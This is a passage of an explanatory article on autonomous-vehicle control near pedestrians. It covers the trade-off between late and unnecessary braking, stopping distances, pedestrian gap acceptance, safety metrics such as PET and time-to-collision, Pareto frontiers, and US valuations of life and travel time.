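# Safety and Efficiency in Autonomous Vehicle Control near Pedestrians

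## What does an autonomous vehicle have to decide when someone may step into the road?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is driven entirely by software, with no human standing by to take over. AVs already work as taxis in ordinary traffic. Waymo, an American company, had covered 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Near pedestrians, the software has to choose a speed without knowing what they will do next. The controller makes this choice, setting acceleration and braking based on what the rest of the software perceives and predicts. If it brakes too late, the car can hit someone, but if it brakes for everyone standing near the road, it delays its riders and the traffic behind, usually unnecessarily. Researchers look for controllers that are both safe and efficient, and try to measure how much improving one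 worsens the other.

Much of the research starts from the same scene, in which one car comes down a street at 30 km/h and one person stands at the kerb, at a crossing without traffic lights, and may or may not step out. The place where their paths cross is the conflict point. The time gap is the number of seconds until the car would reach that point at its present speed, so a car 25 m away at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) leaves a time gap of 3 seconds. The law does not always specify who goes first. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) notes that some US states require a driver to stop for a pedestrian in such a crossing, while others only require the driver to yield. Its control problem has four inputs (the car's distance from its stopping point, its speed, and the pedestrian's position and speed) and one output,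 the car's acceleration. The pedestrian's intention is not an input because no sensor measures it.

### From sensors to brakes

Engineers usually describe the driving software as a series of steps. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, including the chance that a person at the kerb will cross. Planning picks a speed profile that fits the predictions, and the brakes carry it out after a short delay. Every step can introduce errors. Perception can locate a person half a metre from their true position or classify them as a signpost, and prediction has to estimate whether a person will cross when they may not have decided yet.

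It matters a good deal whether each stage of the vehicle's software passes its uncertainty to the next. If a predictor estimates a 60% chance that a person will wait but sends the planner only "will wait", the planner can't account for the 40% chance that they won't. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026), a system that passed on the probabilities of intent, along with the errors in its forecasts and in its own position, had no collisions in 100 simulated runs. A controller that ignored uncertainty collided in 36% of them. Zero collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would be far too high for a real street, but the gap between the two controllers is too large to be due to chance. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and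 colleagues, 2026) examined a narrower kind of uncertainty, about the type of object the sensors have detected, and found that the planner also handled complex driving scenarios better when it received that information.

Some vehicles do not split driving into separate stages. Axios reports that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" AI systems. A Waymo vice president objects that even the best models hallucinate and that a moving car cannot start over after an error, though Waymo is not neutral because it has a lead to defend. Waymo (2026) describes its own system as using fast sensor processing for moment-to-moment control, while a large model that handles both images and language gives slower hints about unusual situations. The large model is too slow to drive by itself. Either kind of system still has to decide how much to allow for the chance that a person at the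 kerb will step into the road.

### Two ways to be wrong

Late braking means braking too little or too late for someone who does enter the vehicle's path. Unnecessary braking means braking for someone who would not have entered it in time to be at risk. In an invented example, a car passes 1,000 people at the kerb, of whom 20 step out. The predictor gives each person a probability of crossing, and the controller brakes when that probability passes a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, it might brake in time for 14 of the 20 and needlessly for 40 of the other 980. With the threshold at 10%, it might brake in time for 19 and needlessly for 250. As long as some of the people who step out look just like some of the people who wait, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Better prediction can reduce both errors because it separates the two groups.

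*Automated Vehicle Behavior Design for Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, by Jayaraman, Robert and colleagues, measured this trade-off in simulation. The controller minimised a weighted sum of penalties for safety, speed and comfort. It was run 200 times at each of seven weightings against the same simulated pedestrian, which was modelled on people's behaviour in virtual reality. With nearly all the weight on safety, the AV kept an average of 7.3 m from the crossing pedestrian, hit nobody, and took 9.75 seconds to reach its destination. With all the weight on speed, it took 7.46 seconds, but the average distance fell to 4.3 m and it collided in two of the 200 runs (1%). Two collisions are too few to pin down a collision rate. The trade-off of about 2.3 seconds for 3 m of clearance is better supported, since it comes from averages over all the runs.

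In simulations by Kapania and colleagues, a planner that weighs the probabilities of what a pedestrian might do braked unnecessarily. When the simulated pedestrian was only waiting for the car to pass, the planner slowed down anyway to allow for the small chance of a sudden step. Their own rule-based controller drove on, because it reacted only once the pedestrian began to move. Both kept a safe distance in every run, but the conditions were easy. The simulated car was travelling at 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) with no brake delay, so it needed only about 5 m to stop gently and could wait for the first footstep before braking.

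Braking too late and braking unnecessarily harm different people. Late braking can injure the pedestrian. Unnecessary braking delays the riders and makes them uncomfortable, and a sharp stop for no visible reason can cause the next driver to hit the car from behind. It also delays the traffic behind, and the delay multiplies for automated trucks driving in convoy. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wait or cross?* that every following truck must stop when the leading one does, and that frequent sudden braking under heavy load creates further hazards.

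### The distance in which there is a choice

How much any of this matters at a given moment depends on how far away the car is. During the reaction time *t*, before the brakes bite, a car at speed *v* covers *v* × *t*. If it then slows at a constant rate *a*, it needs *v* ÷ *a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v* ÷ 2, which makes the braking distance *v*² ÷ 2*a*. Together:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

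Kapania and colleagues set 2 m/s² as the comfortable limit for braking and 9 m/s² as the most that tyre grip allows. Many researchers use 2.5 m/s² as the threshold for hard braking. At 30 km/h, braking alone takes about 17 m at 2 m/s², 14 m at 2.5 m/s² and 4 m in an emergency stop at 8 m/s². A reaction time of half a second adds 4 m to each distance. The table gives the totals and the time gap each represents, with 50 km/h for comparison.

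| Speed | Stop at 2 m/s² | Stop at 2.5 m/s² | Stop at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 21.5 m (2.6 s) | 18.1 m (2.2 s) | 8.5 m (1.0 s) |
| 50 km/h | 55.2 m (4.0 s) | 45.5 m (3.3 s) | 19.0 m (1.4 s) |

In the 30 km/h row, a car more than 21.5 m from the conflict point can keep its speed and still stop gently if the person steps out. Closer than 8.5 m, it cannot stop in time, though braking still softens the impact. The controller has to decide in the 13 m between, which the car covers in about a second and a half. If it holds speed there and the person steps out, stopping takes 3.2 m/s² from 15 m and nearly 6 m/s² from 10 m. Delaying the decision gives the controller better evidence, since a person who means to cross will at some point lean or take a step, but it leaves less distance to stop. The controller can also slow early. At 20 km/h the emergency distance falls from 8.5 m to under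 5 m, but the car loses a little time whenever the person turns out to be waiting.

Delays in real brakes increase the distance a car needs to stop. Kapania and colleagues tested their controller in a real car on a road near the Berkeley campus, using a simulated pedestrian. When the pedestrian stepped out with a time gap of 2.5 seconds, the car braked at 5 m/s². It was meant to stop 5 m before the crosswalk, but the brakes responded late and it stopped only about 2.5 m before it.

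### Which gaps people take

A controller can make a reasonable guess about whether someone will cross because people don't step out at random. Gap acceptance is a pedestrian's decision to cross in front of a vehicle, given the time gap, and Kapania and colleagues give the usual range from the literature as 3 to 7 seconds. People usually do not cross when the gap is under 3 seconds, and very probably do when it is over 7. The lower figure goes back to Dipietro and King, who filmed pedestrians around 1970 and, in *Pedestrian gap-acceptance*, put the minimum acceptable gap in a single stream of traffic at 3 seconds or 75 feet. Those two numbers agree only for a car doing about 27 km/h, so the rule describes slow streets. The minimum may be about 3 seconds because crossing a 3.5 m lane at a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s takes 2.5 seconds.

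In newer experiments, the gaps people accepted fall within the range, mostly in its upper half. Ye and colleagues showed 603 people a virtual-reality video of a convoy of automated trucks at 20 km/h, with the gaps between trucks growing from 2 to 9 seconds. The average accepted gap was 5.35 seconds, and about 10% of people accepted 3 seconds or less. In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024) analysed an experiment in which 60 people in each country walked across a virtual two-lane road with cars at 30 km/h. People crossing alone took a median gap of 6.5 seconds in both countries, but choices varied more in Germany, where the middle half ran from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds. The absolute figures need some caution, because Ye and colleagues cite a comparison at a crosswalk in Virginia in which the critical gap, roughly the shortest that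 people will take, was 5.1 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in virtual reality.

Pedestrians seem to accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars. Petzoldt (2014), in *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates*, showed students clips of an approaching car and asked whether they would cross. They accepted gaps averaging 3.57 seconds at 30 km/h but only 2.98 seconds at 50 km/h. When asked to estimate when the car would arrive, the same students gave later times for the faster car, and by their own estimates the accepted gaps were almost identical, at 3.80 and 3.70 seconds. They seem to have wanted the same margin at both speeds but misjudged how much time they had. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, reproduced the effect with a model that learns to cross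 as well as it can with noisy vision, which suggests that the effect may be a sensible adaptation to imperfect eyesight. Much of the street research seems to disagree. Theofilatos, Ziakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *To cross or not to cross?*, pooled 14 publications and found that the odds of crossing fall by 10% with each unit of vehicle speed. Part of the conflict probably comes from whether researchers hold distance or time gap fixed. At a given distance, a faster car leaves less time, so people are rightly less willing to cross, but at a given time gap the faster car is farther away and looks safer than it is.

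The speed effect is worse in older people. In Petzoldt's second experiment, people aged 65 to 80 wanted gaps about 1.6 seconds longer than younger adults did at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h the difference disappeared, even though older people walk more slowly and, according to *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information*, take about a second longer to set off.

The effect of waiting is less settled. Several of the field studies that Ye and colleagues list, including one of 11,500 pedestrians in Shanghai, found that people become more willing to accept a gap the longer they wait. Others found the reverse, and the pooled analysis by Theofilatos and colleagues found no significant effect. Data from Germany and Japan may explain the disagreement. Accepted gaps shrank as people let more cars go by (in Germany, from 6.2 seconds after two missed gaps to 5.5 seconds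 after five), yet the people who had waited longest in seconds took slightly larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cautious people, who wait longer and also choose larger gaps. If they are right, a controller should not treat a long wait alone as a sign that someone is about to dash.

Circumstances around the crossing also affect the decision. When a virtual companion crossed on a 4-second gap, the German participants' median dropped by one second. Che, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports*, found among 33 people that poor visibility and larger vehicles led to longer waits and larger gaps. Obstructed views still shortened the post-encroachment time, the seconds between one road user leaving the conflict point and the other arriving there. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, collect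 evidence that people who have started to cross may change their minds and step back, or break into a run. The car's own behaviour also affects the decision, because pedestrians tend to take a slow approach or an early stop as a sign that the car is giving way. A controller that brakes for a person who meant to wait may therefore lead that person to cross.

At higher speeds, a car may not be able to stop gently for someone who steps out. The average student in Petzoldt's first experiment would have stepped out in front of a 30 km/h car about 30 m away, and a gentle stop from that speed takes 21.5 m. At 50 km/h the same student would have stepped out at about 41 m, but a gentle stop takes 55 m, so the car would have to brake at 2.8 m/s², which is already hard braking. Most such people would be across before the car arrived, so the braking is for those who misjudge the gap or stumble. A controller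 can therefore hold its speed past a waiting person at 30 km/h and respond to the first step, but at 50 km/h it has to decide whether to brake earlier, on weaker evidence that the person will cross.

These figures all come from people who watched the traffic and chose whether to cross, but some pedestrians do neither. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, reports that a Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock in a Santa Monica school zone on 23 January 2026. Waymo says the child stepped out from behind an SUV and suffered minor injuries, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If the car was braking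 at between 5 and 8 m/s², it would have stopped within another metre, and braking a tenth of a second sooner would have prevented the collision.

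## How are safety margins, unnecessary braking and delay measured?

A collision, such as the one in Santa Monica, shows that the car braked too late. But nearly all encounters end without contact, so researchers use the recorded movements to work out how close the car and the person came and how much the car's caution delayed it. They have several measures for this, and two of them can rank the same pair of controllers in opposite orders.

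### Collisions

The collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the number of runs or the distance driven. It is the measure closest to what people care about, but collisions are so rare that estimating it takes a great deal of driving. After *n* runs without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, so it takes about 30,000 collision-free runs to show that a controller hits fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. A simulator can supply that many runs, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated pedestrians are.

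A plain count also treats a nudge at walking pace like an impact at 50 km/h. Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025), in *HABIT*, built test scenes from recorded human movements for the driving simulator CARLA, and they convert the speed of each impact, *v* in m/s, into a probability of serious injury:

probability of serious injury = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3.164 − 0.288*v*))

This gives about 32% at 30 km/h and 70% at 50 km/h. It also gives 4% at a speed of zero, so it overstates the harm of very gentle contacts, the kind to expect when a car has almost stopped.

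### One crossing, worked through

Two measures capture much of the trade-off between safety and delay in a single crossing. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the conflict point and the other reaching it. Vehicle time lost is how much longer the car takes to cover the same stretch with a pedestrian than without one. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the time lost by simulating every run twice, once with nobody at the crossing.

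Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) is 50 m, or 6 seconds, from the conflict point when a person steps out. The person clears the car's path after 4 seconds. If the car holds its speed, it arrives 2 seconds later, so the post-encroachment time (PET) is 2 seconds and the car loses no time.

Now suppose the controller brakes at once to a full stop at 2 m/s² and then pulls away at the same rate. Braking takes *v* ÷ *a* = 4.2 seconds and covers 17.4 m, which the car would otherwise have covered in half the time. So the braking loses *v* ÷ 2*a* = 2.1 seconds, and getting back up to speed loses the same again:

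vehicle time lost = *v* ÷ 2*a* (braking) + time at a standstill + *v* ÷ 2*a* (restarting)

With no time at a standstill, the total is 4.2 seconds. The car stops 33 m short of the conflict point just after the person has left its path. It reaches the point 10.2 seconds after the start, so PET rises to 6.2 seconds.

Slowing down delays the car much less than stopping. If the car brakes to a lower speed *u* and immediately accelerates back to *v*, the delay is (*v* − *u*)² ÷ (*a* × *v*). Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h causes a delay of about half a second, a ninth of the delay from a full stop. The table compares the three responses, assuming that the person keeps walking at 1.4 m/s.

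| Measure | Car holds its speed | Slows to 20 km/h, recovers | Stops, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.2 s |
| Vehicle time lost | 0 s | 0.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Smallest distance to the person | 2.8 m | 3.4 m | 8.5 m |
| Time-to-collision | none | none | none |
| Deceleration needed to stay safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest deceleration used | 0 | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

The full stop has three times the PET of holding speed, but the danger to the person is the same, because in every case they had cleared the path before the car arrived. When the person crosses first and doesn't react to the car, PET equals the time gap, minus the time the person needs to clear the path, plus any time the car loses before the conflict point. The full stop's extra 4.2 seconds of PET are therefore its 4.2 seconds of delay, counted again as safety. Wang and colleagues chose not to maximise PET for this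 reason, noting that a very high value may only mean that the car braked far too early.

A larger margin does give some protection. If the person had fallen just before leaving the path, the car that held its speed would have been 17 m away and, after a half-second reaction, would have had to brake at about 2.8 m/s². That is harder than comfortable braking but well within what the tyres can do. At a PET of half a second, the same fall would have ended in a collision. The first second or two of PET therefore matter a great deal, while the fifth and sixth add almost no protection.

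PET is also undefined if the person steps back to the kerb, and it ignores how fast the car is going when it passes. It depends on where the car stops, too. If the car in the example brakes later and stops right at the edge of the person's path, it still loses 4.2 seconds, but half of the loss comes after the conflict point and PET is only 4.1 seconds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, deal with the main problem with PET by treating both low and high values as bad. They call the car aggressive below 1 second and conservative from 2 seconds upwards. Autoware, the open-source driving software they tested, was conservative in 93% of its simulated runs at a crosswalk.

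### Distance, time-to-collision and the braking needed

Minimum distance is the smallest separation between car and person during the encounter. It is easy to compute, but in the worked crossing the smallest distance comes as the car drives past someone who is already walking away. It also ignores speed, although a car passing 1.5 m from a person is more dangerous at 50 km/h than at a crawl. The result also depends on whether researchers measure between centres or between edges, which differ by more than 2.5 m when the person is straight ahead of a 5 m car. Liu and colleagues measure from edge to edge and only while the person is in the car's path. By that definition, the car that held its speed in the worked crossing kept almost 17 m from the person.

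Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until the two would collide if neither changed speed or direction:

TTC = distance ÷ closing speed

TTC exists only when the vehicle and pedestrian are on course to collide, so it never exists in the worked crossing. It doesn't exist for a person standing at the kerb either, and is already small when it appears with their first step. *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR* (Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi, 2026) shows how much this can affect a result. Participants crossed a virtual road in front of either AVs or human-driven cars. In Newcastle, a version of TTC could be used in 687 sessions, while a measure based on predicted arrival times, which also covers near misses, could be used in 1,710. With the arrival-time measure, AV sessions fell into the riskiest group more often than human-driven sessions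 (31% against 23%). With TTC they fell into it slightly less often, a difference that chance could explain. In Toronto, the arrival-time measure covered fewer sessions than TTC, and neither measure showed a clear difference between AVs and human-driven cars.

TTC is also misleading when the car is almost stationary, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. A car creeping at 0.1 m/s half a metre from someone's legs has a TTC of 5 seconds, which would not normally count as dangerous, and once it stops its TTC is infinite. A few seconds of creeping can therefore dominate the average over a run, so researchers normally report the minimum. This weakness at low speed can lead to missed collisions. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), an emergency-braking monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a car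 ahead. All 75 were slow approaches to a stopped car, where the monitor's measures of urgency stayed below their alarm thresholds until contact.

A low minimum TTC may reflect slow braking or simply a person who appeared very late. Liu and colleagues try to separate these. For each test case they calculate the minimum TTC of an ideal car that brakes immediately to stop 4 m short (*T*₀) and of one that begins 1.5 seconds later, which they take as a typical human delay (*T*₁.₅). They then score the observed minimum, *T*:

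score = ln(*T*₀ ÷ *T*) ÷ ln(*T*₀ ÷ *T*₁.₅)

A score of 0 matches the instant reaction, 1 matches the delayed one, and anything higher means the controller did worse than a surprised human who brakes properly. The score depends on the 4 m target and the 1.5 seconds, but it doesn't penalize the controller for a hard scenario.

The deceleration needed to stay safe asks how hard the car must brake to reach the conflict point no earlier than the person leaves it. Researchers call it deceleration-to-safety time, although it is a deceleration. If the car is a distance *d* away at speed *v* and the person needs *t* more seconds, and the car doesn't have to stop completely, it is

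deceleration needed = 2(*v* × *t* − *d*) ÷ *t*²

If the car is 20 m away instead of 50 m and the person still needs 4 seconds, the required deceleration is 1.7 m/s², which is ordinary, gentle braking. This measure can be compared directly with what the brakes can deliver. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses it for that reason to study heavy trucks, whose braking is limited and gets worse in rain. Its weakness is that a controller has to estimate *t*, which can be read off the recording only after the event.

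### Comfort and waiting

The hard-braking rate is usually the share of runs in which the car's deceleration exceeds a limit, typically 2.5 m/s², at least once. A run that peaks at 2.6 m/s² therefore counts the same as one that peaks at 9 m/s², and a hard stop that prevented a collision counts the same as an unnecessary one. The rate can also miss unnecessary braking, as in the worked crossing, where the full stop wasted 4.2 seconds but never exceeded the limit.

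Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³, and passengers feel it as a lurch. If the brakes in the example build up to 2 m/s² within half a second, the jerk is 4 m/s³, so a car can be jerky without braking hard. Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, flag jerk above 2.5 m/s³ in recordings of automated vehicles in Washington, D.C., and found that about three quarters of the vehicles exceeded it at some point. Calculating jerk from recorded positions requires taking differences three times. With a position every tenth of a second, a 1 cm error in one position shifts the raw jerk by 10 to 30 m/s³. The data therefore have to be smoothed first, as Elayan and Kontar do, and the number of vehicles that exceed the threshold depends partly on the smoothing.

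Vehicle time lost leaves out delay to the traffic behind the car, and it counts a stop that prevented an injury the same as an unnecessary one. An older alternative compares the car with a human driver. *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings* (2017) divided the AV's time through a simulated crossing by that of a simulated human driver who met the same pedestrian, and the AV needed about 70% as long. A ratio below 1 may come from better judgement or from less caution, and the ratio alone isn't enough to determine which.

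Pedestrian delay needs its own measure, waiting time, which runs from reaching the kerb to stepping off it. If the person in the example had let a 5 m car pass, they would have waited about 6.6 seconds while vehicle time lost stayed at zero. A controller that never gives way would therefore look perfectly efficient if only the car's time were counted. Ye and colleagues point out that waiting time is a poor measure of safety because it reflects the decision to cross, not the margin left. Cautious people also wait longer whatever the car does, so waiting time does not isolate the effect of the car's behaviour.

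### Worst cases, averages and cut-offs

Wang and colleagues ran different settings of one controller against the same 100 simulated encounters. One setting had a mean PET of 5.32 seconds and a minimum of 1.23 seconds. Another had a lower mean, 4.96 seconds, but a higher minimum, 1.80 seconds. The first setting is therefore safer by its mean, but the second is safer by its worst encounter. A few long stops can raise the mean without changing the closest encounter. Al-Haideri and colleagues also object to summarising risk by a single mean or median, because a small share of encounters accounts for most of the danger. However, a single unusual run can determine the minimum, which can only fall or stay the same as runs are added, so comparing the minimum of 100 runs with the minimum of 1,000 is unfair. The fifth percentile and the share of runs below a cut-off are both steadier measures.

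The most common cut-offs are conventions. Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis, in *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*, list studies whose PET limits run from 1 to 5.5 seconds, sometimes combined with a speed limit. For TTC, many authors use a limit of 1.5 seconds, which dates from the 1980s, but others use limits of up to 4.5 seconds. Orfanou and colleagues conclude that this inconsistency makes results hard to compare. Liu and colleagues, unusually, give a source for each boundary that has one and call the rest "engineering calibrations". For hard braking, Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 m/s², Elayan and Kontar at 2.0 m/s² if it lasts at least three frames, and the studies in the review mostly above 3 m/s².

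These thresholds don't mark any physical change. From 30 km/h, a stop at 2.4 m/s² is only about 1 m longer than a stop at 2.6 m/s², but only the second counts as hard braking under a 2.5 m/s² limit. As with a controller's braking threshold, changing a measurement threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed dangers, and vice versa. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) illustrates this with recorded traffic. A ranking of controllers is more credible if it stays the same when the time threshold changes from 1.5 to 2 seconds.

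### Counting braking that nobody needed

Judging whether braking was unnecessary requires knowing what would have happened without it, which a simulator can show by rerunning the same trial with the brakes off. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* counts a braking command as false if the trial without braking ends with no collision. In trials with something crossing the car's path, the paper's monitor braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases (1.12%) and braked in 76% of the avoidable collisions. The test is clear but strict, since it also counts a stop as unnecessary when the car would otherwise have narrowly missed someone. It is valid only if the simulated person would have walked the same way whether or not the car braked.

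The 1.12% false-alarm rate also makes the monitor look better than it would be on a street. If one passing in 1,000 needed emergency braking, the monitor would on average brake unnecessarily about 11 times and correctly 0.76 times per 1,000 passings, so over nine in ten of its stops would be false alarms.

Ramesh and colleagues measure unnecessary braking with a false positive braking rate, which is the number of braking events with no pedestrian crossing divided by all braking events. The driving system InterFuser scored 0.33, and 0.64 when every pedestrian was standing idle. Nobody crossed in the idle test, so one would expect a score of 1. The remaining braking events were presumably for other traffic, so the score depends on how much else there is to brake for. It also depends on how many people cross. The full stop in the worked crossing would count as justified by this measure, because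 someone did cross, but as unnecessary by the rerun method.

A third approach is to apply a rule to logged data. *MIND-CAVs* (2026), which studies vehicles that coordinate their manoeuvres, counts braking as unnecessary when a vehicle's speed falls by more than 5 km/h between two consecutive log entries and no other vehicle is within 50 m. The rule could easily be adapted to pedestrians, but its numbers need checking. At about ten entries a second, a drop of 5 km/h between entries is a deceleration of 14 m/s², more than tyres can produce, so the rule as written would never detect an ordinary needless stop.

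Liu and colleagues assess whether the car braked harder than necessary, given what the pedestrian actually did. They compare the car's deceleration with the decelerations that would have left 4 m and 0.75 m of clearance. Braking harder than the 4 m value is on the side of over-braking. This method doesn't require guessing the pedestrian's intentions, but it only works for pedestrians who entered the car's path.

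Unnecessary braking is hardest to identify on real streets when the person stayed on the kerb. They may never have meant to cross, or they may have been about to step out when something changed their mind. Braking can also look necessary in the log when it actually caused the crossing, because the car slowed and the person took that as an invitation. No analysis of a single recording can show whether the braking was necessary, but researchers can estimate the proportion of stops that were unnecessary. If 2% of people with a similar position, posture and time gap step out in front of cars that hold their speed, then about 98 in 100 stops for such people are unnecessary, although no one can tell which ones. This estimate requires data from cars that didn't brake, which a fleet that brakes for everyone will never record.

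### Do near misses predict crashes?

All these measures are stand-ins for injuries, so it matters whether places or controllers with more near misses also have more crashes. The largest recent test is a Google study of hard braking by human drivers, *From Lagging to Leading*. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) matched hard-braking events from cars connected to Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, after allowing for road type, ramps and lanes. In Google's summary, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) propose the events as an early indicator of crash risk.

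Roads with more hard braking have more crashes, but the strength of this link varies widely between states. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate is 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If that is the natural logarithm, a road with twice the hard-braking rate has about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The braking data come from recent months and the crash data from the preceding years, so the comparison can only reflect lasting features of a road. The link is not specific to pedestrians and may not hold for AVs. A human driver who brakes hard has usually been surprised by something, whereas software may brake hard because it misclassified a signpost as a person.

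The evidence for PET is weaker. In Pennsylvania, cameras at fifteen signalised intersections recorded vehicles passing pedestrians and cyclists with a PET under 3 seconds. In *Evaluating the reliability of automatically generated pedestrian and bicycle crash surrogates*, Sengupta, Guler and colleagues (2023) report that reviewers watched 1,470 of these events and judged only 89 (6%) to be real conflicts. A short PET can also occur when both road users are aware of each other and neither is in danger. In *A relative approach to the validation of surrogate measures of safety*, Johnsson, Laureshyn and D'Agostino (2021) tested minimum TTC and PET at six intersections in northern Europe where earlier research indicated which layouts were safer for cyclists. The results for minimum TTC matched that research, but those for PET did not. The study covered only six intersections and looked at cyclists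 rather than pedestrians, but it gives some reason to trust minimum TTC more than PET when minimum TTC can be calculated.

A strong correlation between near misses and crashes can be misleading because busy places have more of both, so evaluating a controller requires comparing near misses per encounter. Orfanou and colleagues found that near-miss measures still lack checks against real crashes, especially for automated vehicles.

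### The Pareto frontier

No single number is enough to compare controllers, so researchers often plot them on several measures at once. Suppose that in the same 1,000 test runs controller A loses 1 second on average and hits 4 people, B loses 2 seconds and hits 2, and C loses 2.5 seconds and hits 3. B is both faster and safer than C, but choosing between A and B means trading delay against collisions. The controllers that no other beats on every measure form the Pareto frontier. A controller can be on the frontier and still be a bad one. A car that never moves is on it because nothing is safer, and a car that never brakes is on it because nothing is faster. The frontier also includes only controllers that someone has tried, so a better one can shift it.

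Elayan and Kontar applied the idea to recorded driving instead of simulated controllers. The US Department of Transportation released their data in January 2025. The data cover four intersections with pedestrians and cyclists in the Foggy Bottom district of Washington, and half a kilometre of the I-395 freeway. The automated vehicles on the freeway needed constant supervision and those in the city needed a driver ready to take over, so none were AVs in the strict sense.

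Elayan and Kontar score every moment of driving from 0 to 1 on safety, efficiency and interaction. A neural network learns how much distance is normal in a given situation, and the safety score falls when another road user is unusually close. The efficiency score is higher when the vehicle ahead is close and when the vehicle behind doesn't amplify the braking. The interaction score is higher when jerk is low and braking is gentle. A moment is on the frontier if no other moment is at least as good on all three scores and better on one. Elayan and Kontar found 43 such moments, 0.23% of the total, and fitted a smooth surface through them. The frontier moments averaged 0.92 for safety, 0.94 for efficiency and 0.76 for interaction, compared with 0.76, 0.80 and 0.50 for the rest. The typical distance from the surface was largest for interaction (0.45, compared with 0.19 for safety and 0.15 for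 efficiency), so these vehicles had the most room to improve in smoothness.

The 0.23% doesn't support their conclusion that good balance is rare in real driving. It implies a total of about 18,700 moments, and if the three scores were unrelated random numbers, about 55 of those moments would land on the frontier by chance. The actual count of 43 is therefore almost no evidence of how the cars drove. The distances from the frontier are more informative, but they have problems too. The safety model's estimate of normal spacing is off by 6.4 m on average, which is a large error near a pedestrian. The method also compares moments in different situations, so a car cruising behind steady traffic can outscore one braking well for someone in the road.

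## How much delay is a reduction in risk worth, and who decides?

The Pareto frontier narrows the choice of controller but doesn't settle it. In the example above, controller A lost 1 second per run and hit 4 people in 1,000 runs, while B lost 2 seconds and hit 2. Over those 1,000 runs, choosing B adds 1,000 seconds of delay and avoids two collisions. That is about eight minutes per collision avoided, which almost anyone would accept. Controllers on real roads hit far fewer people, though, and at some point another second of delay reduces risk too little to be worthwhile. Finding that point requires putting a value on time and on injury.

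### When braking is worth its cost

Suppose a controller has to decide whether to brake now for a person at the kerb. Let *p* be the chance that the car hits them if it never brakes, *L* the cost of that collision, *s* the share of the expected harm that braking now would prevent, and *C* the cost of braking. Braking is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*L* × *s*)

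The value *C* ÷ (*L* × *s*) is the braking threshold, the chance of a collision above which the car should brake.

The share *s* should count only the harm that braking now prevents and braking a moment later would not, because the alternative to braking now is usually to hold speed and brake if the person steps out. For a car at 30 km/h that is 30 m from the conflict point, *s* is close to zero, since the car could wait until 21.5 m and still stop gently. As the car gets closer, *s* rises, and it stays well above zero even when the car can no longer stop in time. By the injury formula that Ramesh and colleagues use, cutting the impact speed from 30 to 15 km/h lowers the chance of a serious injury from 32% to 12%, so braking still prevents about 60% of the harm.

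### What US policy pays for a life and for a minute

The threshold depends on the value of preventing a death and the value of travel time, and the U.S. Department of Transportation publishes both. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, gives $13.7 million per life for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025. This figure adds up what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, and is not the price of a particular person's life. If a million people would each pay $13.70 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. For travel time, the department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides for grant applicants, uses $21.80 per person per hour and 1.52 people per car. The slides use 2024 prices,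 so the matching value per life is $13.7 million.

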